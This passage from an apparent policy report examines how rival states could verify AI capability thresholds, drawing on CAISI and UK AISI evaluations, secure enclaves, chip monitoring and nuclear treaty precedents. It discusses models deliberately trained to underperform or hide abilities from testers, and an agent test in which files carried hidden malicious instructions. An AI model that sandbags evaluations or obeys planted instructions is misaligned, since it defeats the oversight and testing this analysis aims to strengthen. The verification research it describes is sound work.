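| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

On the other two mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99 and 100 per cent, too close to the maximum for a ratio to mean much. All the ratios in the table are below 14, partly because tasks that both models always complete, or never complete, bring the models' averages closer together. This effect is unlikely to explain why the ratio is about 5 for hacking and 1.3 for science problems. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from human exam data.

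The total also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Across V4's nine benchmarks, the hacking test and the abstract puzzles would each count for a fifth of the total, and PortBench for a tenth. These are the three tests on which V4 did worst relative to GPT-5.5, and together they would make up half the total. The three mathematics tests would together make up a fifth.

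An equally weighted average is reasonable for a general comparison but of little use in a treaty, because a model could be 8 months behind overall and still exceed the treaty's threshold for hacking. Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" hides which abilities differ.

### What outsiders could check

CAISI took several steps to make its result credible. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It ran the model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave all the models comparable software and token budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a mistake in its setup.

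These steps leave gaps. CAISI's report cites no dated public record of the advance commitment. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so reproducing that score shows that the model was running properly, but not that CAISI's agent software worked well with it on long hacking or programming tasks. V4's hacking score was an estimate from a subset of the 285 challenges.

PortBench is private, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also private. This secrecy stops developers from training on the tests, but it also keeps them from checking whether the questions are faulty.

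DeepSeek could have challenged the hacking score, since the test and V4's parameters are both public. The American scores would have been harder to check. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, says that CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public can't use those versions. China can therefore check much of what CAISI reports about Chinese models, but it has to trust CAISI's scores for the American ones.

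Florian Brand made the most detailed criticism of the V4 evaluation. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large gap to the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and contrast it with the gap on Epoch AI's index, which has stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months. They also argue that CAISI's simple test software understates all the models' abilities, because developers train them to work with more elaborate tools. They cite Bun, a programming tool that has been moved from one language to another with a million lines of changes, although results on tests like PortBench suggest that models can't do such work. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

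The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published the opposite finding. A political motive doesn't make the result wrong, though, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of roughly a seven-month American lead.

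Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to the V4 evaluation. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry did respond to a different American accusation, that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. The ministry called the charge baseless and accused Washington of applying a double standard to protect its dominance, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. If China responded to an unwelcome test result in the same way, the dispute would be about American motives, and better statistics would not settle it.

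### A second government's figures

Britain has tested some of the same models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 and GLM-5.2 about 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models the institute tested through most of 2025. The table shows its results alongside CAISI's.

| Model | Evaluator | Tests | Gap |
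|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | Five domains combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Worse than a model released 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All domains combined | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
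| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't contradict CAISI's estimate of 8. The British estimate covers only hacking, while CAISI's also includes mathematics, where V4 nearly matches the frontier, and abstract puzzles, where it does badly. The British range also includes GLM-5.2, which came out about two months after V4. The token budgets differed too, with UK AISI allowing five attempts of 2.5 million tokens at each short task and CAISI setting a limit of a million "weighted" tokens, which count each input token as a fraction of an output token. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to adapt its tests to them.

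CAISI's two overall figures aren't directly comparable either. The benchmarks it lists for GLM-5.2 in July include no abstract puzzles, which were among V4's weakest areas in May. That change may explain part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from 8 months to 6.

UK AISI's and CAISI's results match most closely on GLM-5.2's hacking performance. Both institutes found it similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, although they used different tasks. This is some evidence that CAISI doesn't simply mark Chinese models down. It is weaker evidence that rival states could agree, because Britain and the United States are allies. CAISI also runs its tests in software that UK AISI developed, and the two institutes have since published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

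A treaty that banned models above a capability threshold would also reverse developers' incentives. In 2026 a developer gains customers from a high score, so an outside tester mainly has to guard against exaggeration. Under the treaty, a developer would want a low score. An inspector can expose an exaggerated score by failing to reproduce it, but a low score can come from either an honest test of a weak model or a half-hearted test of a strong one. CAISI's success in questioning DeepSeek's figures is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a state hiding an ability.

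### Four checks

Scher and Thiergart observe that outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trusting developers not to work against the tester. A state that can't extend that trust to its rival has to establish four things:

1. The model in the test is the one that the rival has trained or is using.
2. The rival has no stronger model that it has kept out of the test.
3. The testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance.
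4. The report contains all the results, including the inconvenient ones.

Open weights make it easy to identify the model being tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so it knew which parameters were producing the answers. Anyone can confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

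A government that tests a model through the developer's online service cannot be sure that inspectors and ordinary users get the same model. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes how Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a later DeepSeek model through the company's public interface, without special access. Such tests are useful for studying a product, but they cannot rule out deception. Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release, so the parties would need a rule on how large a change requires a new test.

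A rival that has a model's parameters can try to elicit the model's capabilities itself, so it does not need to know how hard the developer tried. It can use its own tools and money, and fine-tune the model. It may still need the developer's advice. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform. Having the parameters helps testers look for this but doesn't guarantee that they will find it. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was sufficient once AI is advanced enough. A November report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises a related concern about open-weight models, warning that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

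A state could mislead others with accurate results if it didn't report every test it ran on its own model. The specimen clause, for example, forbids a model that takes over a network in at least 5 of 20 attempts. A model whose true success rate is 35 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than 5 times, and so passing. If the state secretly ran the whole test ten times, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one passing result to report.

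If a model's weights are open, a rival state can run its own test instead of relying on the report. If the model is closed, the parties would have to fix the number of runs in advance and keep a record of each one. A tester using private questions could publish a hash of the question set before the test and reveal the questions after retiring them, which would prove that it hadn't changed them to suit the result.

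### Hidden models

Other states can't tell from open weights whether a state has a stronger model than the one it has published. CAISI's chart of the gap between the two countries covers only publicly released models, so it shows the minimum each country's developers can do. A treaty might encourage a state to publish a harmless model for inspection and keep a dangerous one for itself.

The fear that a rival is hiding stronger models limits how much any evaluation can reassure a state. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worry that China has a secret advantage. She considers this anxiety largely psychological and thinks many of the claims behind it are wrong. But as long as each government can keep models secret, no test result can refute the other's suspicion.

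Inspectors looking for hidden models therefore have to start with the chips, even if the agreement sets its threshold by capability. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train one model together and only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply can't come from far away. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

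Inspectors must then work out what the chips have been doing. They subtract the declared computation they have verified from what the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run. Honest operators can also have large remainders, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP may really use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors accepted that explanation without checking it, a cheat could use it to hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, five times the amount at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban a run.

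An agreement that monitored only chips in China and the United States would miss any computing power that Chinese companies rented in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies.

Even complete chip records would only give an upper limit on the computation a hidden model could have used. To judge whether such a model could be dangerous, the inspecting state would have to estimate what a rival could achieve with that much computation, perhaps using secret algorithms. A capability threshold removes the need for this estimate only when testers can examine the model.

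Intelligence agencies, whistle-blowers and interviews with staff can provide some of the missing evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect that wide use of a very capable model in an economy or an army would often be noticeable. They think its use in cyber operations or in developing further AI would be hard to detect, and these are among the uses an agreement would most need to catch.

### Secure enclaves and attested tests

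For closed models, the main technical proposal is to run the tests in a secure enclave, which engineers also call a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. A test between two states might go as follows:

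1. Both states read the testing software, approve it and record its hash.
2. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with its questions.
3. The enclave proves that it is running the approved software, and each side then releases the key to its own material.
4. The test runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.
5. The chip signs a record containing the results and the hashes of the model and the software.
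6. Inspectors compare the model's hash with that of the model the developer actually uses.

Inspectors could trace the model back further by rerunning the last part of its training and checking that they arrive at the same parameters.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this approach mostly solved in principle, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough. Nvidia's version then worked only with a single H100. V4's 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about twenty H100s. Newer hardware may have removed that limit. But a government that owns the building can attack the chip physically, and Nvidia didn't design its system to resist advanced physical attacks.

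An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the company that makes the chip and protects its keys. China would have to trust an American company, and the United States might have to trust a Chinese one, because DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. The parties could instead build a data centre that both trusted, or let inspectors work beside the developer's staff. Inspectors would have more freedom to experiment there than in an enclave, but they would also see more secrets.

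The US government has begun research on part of this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that its owners keep private. They will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. The work is meant to support voluntary standards and companies that adopt AI. The announcement gives national security as one reason for confidentiality but does not mention inspections between hostile states. If the research succeeds, developers could more easily let outsiders test a closed model, but this would not by itself complete any of the four checks.

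| What the rival must verify | Open weights | Attested test in an enclave | Chip monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the real one | Easy for the published model | Yes, if the hardware is secure and inspectors can examine the model in use | Helps link a model to its training run |
| No stronger model is hidden | No help | No help | Essential, though it leaves gaps |
| Elicitation was in earnest | The rival can do its own | Shows that the agreed procedure ran, not that it was good enough | No help |
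| Results are complete | The rival can run its own tests | Only if the parties also record every run | Can reveal undeclared test runs |

Publishing a model's weights thus removes most of the trust problem for that model, but it also lets anyone use it, including terrorists and criminals. A treaty against dangerous models could hardly require states to publish them, so it would need enclaves or inspectors for the closed models most likely to cross the threshold. Since the leading American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open, the United States would initially have to grant more of this access than China.

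### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

States have already disputed whether a weapon had a forbidden capability. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the greatest distance at which its owner had tested it, and that of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. A cruise missile capable of flying a banned range could therefore violate the treaty even if nobody had flown it that far.

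In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and eventually gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant to be based on land. Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, he said, and together the tests gave it a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

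Russia showed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military officers in January 2019. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew. NATO allies supported the American accusation, but Russia never accepted it and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The parties had agreed on the threshold to the kilometre, but this didn't help them because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and neither side had a routine way to examine the other's missiles. The United States kept much of its intelligence secret to protect its sources, so other countries had to decide whom to believe. A government that learned of a hidden AI model from a spy would also have to choose between exposing the spy and asking other countries to take its word.

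The pair of flight tests also has a close parallel in AI. A state could report one test of its strongest model without tools and another of its best tools with a weaker model. Both reports could be accurate and both results below the threshold, even though the strongest model with the best tools would score far above it. A treaty would have to require tests of the combination that the state could use.

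Model tests are harder to observe than missile tests. Radar and satellites can follow a missile in flight, but a secret test inside a data centre may leave no outward sign. Results from a published model are easier to check, however, because either government can download V4 and repeat a test that the other disputes, whereas the United States had no copy of the 9M729 to fly.

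## What joint testing has achieved and what it could supply

The United States and Russia argued for years about the range of the 9M729 missile without measuring it together. In joint testing, states design, run or interpret evaluations of AI models together, ideally before they have a result to dispute. Allied and friendly governments have done this since 2024. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks, which the American side expects to cover testing.

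### Three exercises in how to test

In 2024 several governments' AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has no Chinese member. That October and November, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the network knew that models probably already scored close to the maximum on two of them, but accepted this because it wanted to learn what happens when three governments try to run the same test.

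At first the three teams got different scores. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. After exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together, the teams found that they had allowed different lengths of reasoning and that their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways. Correcting this raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent, so about 60 per cent of the mistakes it had first recorded were caused by the test rather than the model.

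On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores differed because one team put in more effort, not because any team made an error. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 per cent. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 per cent for Singapore and 73.3 per cent for Britain.

A treaty can handle unequal effort fairly easily by counting the higher of two results, as the specimen clause does. Programming errors are harder to handle, because the three teams found theirs only by reading each other's code and transcripts. Transcripts of a hacking test may contain working attacks, which rival states would hesitate to exchange.

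The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested models in conversation. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom as participants. It does not list the United States, which had helped lead the first exercise.

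Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, which the participants translated from English into eight other languages. In some tasks, the agent received an openly harmful request, such as to find a fake passport, and passed only by refusing. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file that contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent had to resist the instruction without refusing the innocent request. All the tools were simulated, so the agents' actions could not affect the real world.

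This part of the exercise measured how agents behave, but a capability threshold needs a measure of what they can do. An agent that refuses to commit fraud passes even if it would be very good at it. The results are still a useful warning about automated scoring. Two language models judged the agents' work, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. UK AISI reports that one judge disagreed with the reviewers about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and that in most languages the judges were too lenient. The reviewers could consult the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have drawn them towards agreement, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. If a treaty's testers relied on such judges to score thousands of transcripts, each side could reasonably reject the other's totals.

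Britain led the cybersecurity part, which did measure ability. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public hacking benchmarks. All three testers started with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied the settings, including the prompts, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model did worse as the temperature rose, while the other's results hardly changed. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

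Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. A treaty drafted that summer might have fixed the limit at 2.5 million because of this result, and within about a year that would have been far too low. AISI later found that the best models could complete hacking tasks that were several times longer when it allowed them 50 million tokens. The participants had already recommended that testers use a comparable model to find the point where extra tokens stop helping, and set the limit above it. Parties to a treaty would do better to agree on a procedure like this than on a number.

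In February 2026 the network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published a statement of principles its members agreed on and questions they had left open.

None of the three exercises tested whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, and the published account of the third doesn't name the models. That probably made cooperation easier, since no developer or government stood to lose anything from a high score. In a treaty test, a developer or government would stand to lose from a high score, and the exercises provide no evidence of how participants would behave in that case.

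### Two allies test a Chinese model

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Unlike the network's exercises, the assessment named the model and reported what it could do.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, takes 41 flaws found in part of Google's Chrome browser and records how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which gives the attacker full control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

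| | ExploitBench score | Flaws on which it gained full control | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It did not refuse any of the work. The institutes concluded that K3 could break into small and weakly defended company systems without further help if it was given a way into the network and told to attack.

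That conclusion is useful to anyone who runs such a system, but it would not settle a case under a treaty. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 2 to 40 per cent, so K3 could be on either side of the specimen clause's 25 per cent threshold. The clause also requires a defended network, and The Last Ones is not defended. Two friendly governments had the model's parameters on their own computers and still did not produce the kind of answer that a capability threshold needs, though they were not trying to. More attempts would have narrowed the range of possible success rates.

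The assessment shows that two governments can jointly endorse one set of figures about a third country's model. They did not need the Chinese government's permission because the model's weights are open. But agreement between allies is weak evidence that rivals could agree. A Chinese institute could repeat the tests on K3 if Britain shared the simulated network, but it could not repeat those on the American models, because the institutes had again switched off some of those models' safeguards.

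### Where Washington and Beijing stand

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and the two governments discussed the subject again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Former American officials argue that safety talks would also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing can hope to learn the same things about Washington, so each side has a reason to say little.

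In September the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Later that month Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration prefers that term to "artificial intelligence".)

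In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most specific public reference to joint work on testing so far, but it is one government's expectation. A caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), describes the September agreement more loosely, as an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

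Even the incident channel needs a threshold for which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted at least minimal safety mechanisms for AI. Asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian account of a Reuters report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's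 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The leaders' agreement therefore covers aims, and drafters would still have to write the definitions that Trump and Xi left out. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty with a binding threshold looks distant, but exchanging test methods doesn't require such a treaty.

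Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. Officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the trade talks, so a dispute over rare earths or chips could end the dialogue before any testers have met.

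### The 150-kiloton limit and the experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of a long dispute over a nuclear testing threshold by taking measurements together. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would keep to the limit.

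Each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake sensors. An explosion's seismic magnitude m rises with its yield Y roughly as

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could work out a for Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less of the energy, and the same explosion produces a higher magnitude there. Suppose a is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan and an analyst uses the Nevada value. The analyst then overestimates the yield by a factor of

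10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.5

and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 380.

American analysts knew about the difference but disagreed about how large a correction to make. From 1984 the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the government's correction was too small, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Data from the Soviet site would have helped, but the treaty did not require the two sides to exchange such data until it was ratified, and the Reagan administration would not ratify it without better verification.

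The two governments broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The main American method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without using the disputed value of *a*. Seismologists could then compare that yield with their own readings of the explosion.

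In June 1990 the two sides agreed on new verification rules that let each take on-site measurements of any test the other planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the rules.

Some of this carries over to AI. The American yield estimates and Singapore's first GSM8K score both contained a systematic error that more readings of the same kind would not have removed. In both cases, the teams corrected it by measuring the same thing and comparing results. In 1988, the American and Soviet governments also chose explosions that nobody had accused of breaking the treaty, so neither risked being found in violation. Open-weight models could serve the same purpose in AI testing. The 1990 rules provided for devices to block signals that might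 reveal a bomb's design, and AI testers might similarly let only agreed scores leave a secure enclave.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what is being measured. An explosion has one yield, and a properly placed cable measures it to within a known error. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, and it sets only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer can also train a model to fail a test on purpose. Inspectors at Semipalatinsk did not face this problem, because a bomb that explodes with less force really does produce a smaller explosion.

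Calibration for AI also goes out of date sooner. Rock doesn't change, so a value of a that the two sides had measured in 1988 would have served them for decades. But the token limit that the network tested in July 2025 was out of date within about a year, so American and Chinese testers would have to repeat their joint measurements regularly, perhaps with each new generation of models.

The political lesson is less encouraging, because joint measurement helped two governments that had decided to settle the matter. The experiment came fourteen years after the original signing, and by 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty. It is unclear whether joint measurement would have helped the two governments in 1984, and AI negotiators cannot realistically wait fourteen years.

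### From shared methods to unreleased models

Two rival states could begin with work that exposes few secrets and go further if it succeeds. The table sets out four steps. The United States and Britain have taken all of them with each other, but the United States and China have not taken any.

| Step | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | How each side claims to test | Elicitation techniques, and the dangers that worry each government |
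| Run parallel tests on open-weight models | Whether two honest teams get the same score | Test questions, and the testers' skill |
| Jointly test released closed models | What these models can do without their safeguards | Working attacks, and some details of how the model runs |
| Jointly test unreleased models | What a coming model can do before its release | The size of a country's lead, its release plans and possibly the model itself |

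The exchange Bessent expects would be the first step. Officials could compare token budgets, test software, scoring rules and when they stop trying to improve a score, without showing each other the test questions. This carries some risk, because a technique that gets more ability out of a model in a test also makes the model more useful outside it. Hacking is a natural place to start, since public benchmarks already exist. Biological weapons would be a worse starting point, because a detailed account of the tests might help someone build a weapon.

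In the second step each country would contribute an open-weight model, for example Kimi K3 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from the United States. The two teams could work as follows:

1. They confirm with a hash that both have the same files, and agree on the tasks, budgets, scoring rules and number of attempts.
2. Each team runs the tests in its own country, and sends the other a hash of its results before either sees the other's.
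3. They exchange the results and look for the causes of any differences.

Sealing the results would keep either team from adjusting its figures to match the other's. The teams would also need far more attempts than the specimen clause allows. If a model's true success rate is 25 per cent and each team makes 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of up to 27 percentage points between their scores in 95 per cent of cases. With 200 attempts each, the gap would be up to about 8 points. The teams should begin with harmless tasks, for which they can exchange full transcripts as the network's teams did, because those tasks would probably reveal most errors in the test software.

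Parallel tests would also supply evidence that supporters of compute thresholds need. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel to lower the compute limit when models reach a given score with less training. If both countries accepted the scores of open-weight models and had a fair estimate of the compute used to train them, they would have a common basis for revising the limit without giving each other access to closed models.

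The two teams could also practise detecting concealed abilities, because matching scores from honest testing would not show that either team could catch cheating. Each would train an open-weight model to hide a harmless ability, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and give it to the other team without revealing what was hidden. A team that kept missing the hidden ability would know not to trust its own negative results. The exercise would still overstate how well testers detect real cheating, because neither government would use its best method of concealment in a practice round.

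The third step is closest to the experiment of 1988. Testers would visit a host's premises and measure a closed model that the public already uses, with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI and CAISI did something similar when they compared K3 with the leading American models. Between rivals, the transcripts are the main difficulty, because a successful hacking test produces working attacks on real software, and the visitors would see them unless the parties shared only the scores. Because the United States would have to grant more of this access, it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to Chinese data centres.

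The American and British institutes reached the fourth step in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The companies gave access voluntarily, and the two governments trusted each other. A rival that tested an unreleased model would learn roughly how far ahead the developer was and when to expect the next release. If Amodei is right that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, both governments will want to keep the size of that lead secret.

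But a capability threshold on release needs this fourth step. A threshold on training needs it too, because testers would have to examine a model while its developer was still working on it. Secure enclaves might limit what the testers learn, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden models.

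## Whether capability thresholds are less conventional than compute figures

Even if American and Chinese testers agreed on every score, their governments would still have to decide which scores made a model illegal. Somebody has to choose a figure like the specimen clause's 5 successes in 20 attempts, just as somebody has to choose a compute figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which critics call arbitrary. A capability threshold looks better founded because it refers to the danger itself.

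Parties to an agreement can settle by convention what to measure, where to set the threshold, and how to measure. Legislators make all three choices when they set speed limits. They regulate speed rather than engine power, choose 50 kilometres an hour rather than 48, and decide how large a camera's error may be before a driver can contest the fine. Facts about crashes guide these choices but don't fully determine them.

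### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons, and it plans its inspections around "significant quantities". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent in the isotope uranium-235, 25 kilograms of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

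Physics constrains these figures but doesn't determine them, because the amount needed depends on the size of the explosion and the builder's skill. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) estimated that a builder with little technical ability needs about 6 kilograms of plutonium for an explosion of 20 kilotons, the size of the Nagasaki bomb, and 3 kilograms for one kiloton. They estimated that a highly capable builder needs 3 kilograms and 1 kilogram, respectively. Somebody therefore has to decide what size of explosion and level of skill inspectors should worry about.

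Cochran and Paine, who worked for an American environmental group, thought inspectors should worry about small bombs and skilled builders. They called the IAEA's values "not technically valid" and proposed 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly an eighth of the official figures. In a reply they reprint, the agency said it had also considered how widely weapons technology was available and what inspections cost. Its spokesman acknowledged that the figures were too high and said that the member states "set the benchmarks." Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed a lower figure because it wasn't clear that terrorists could make a bomb with less material.

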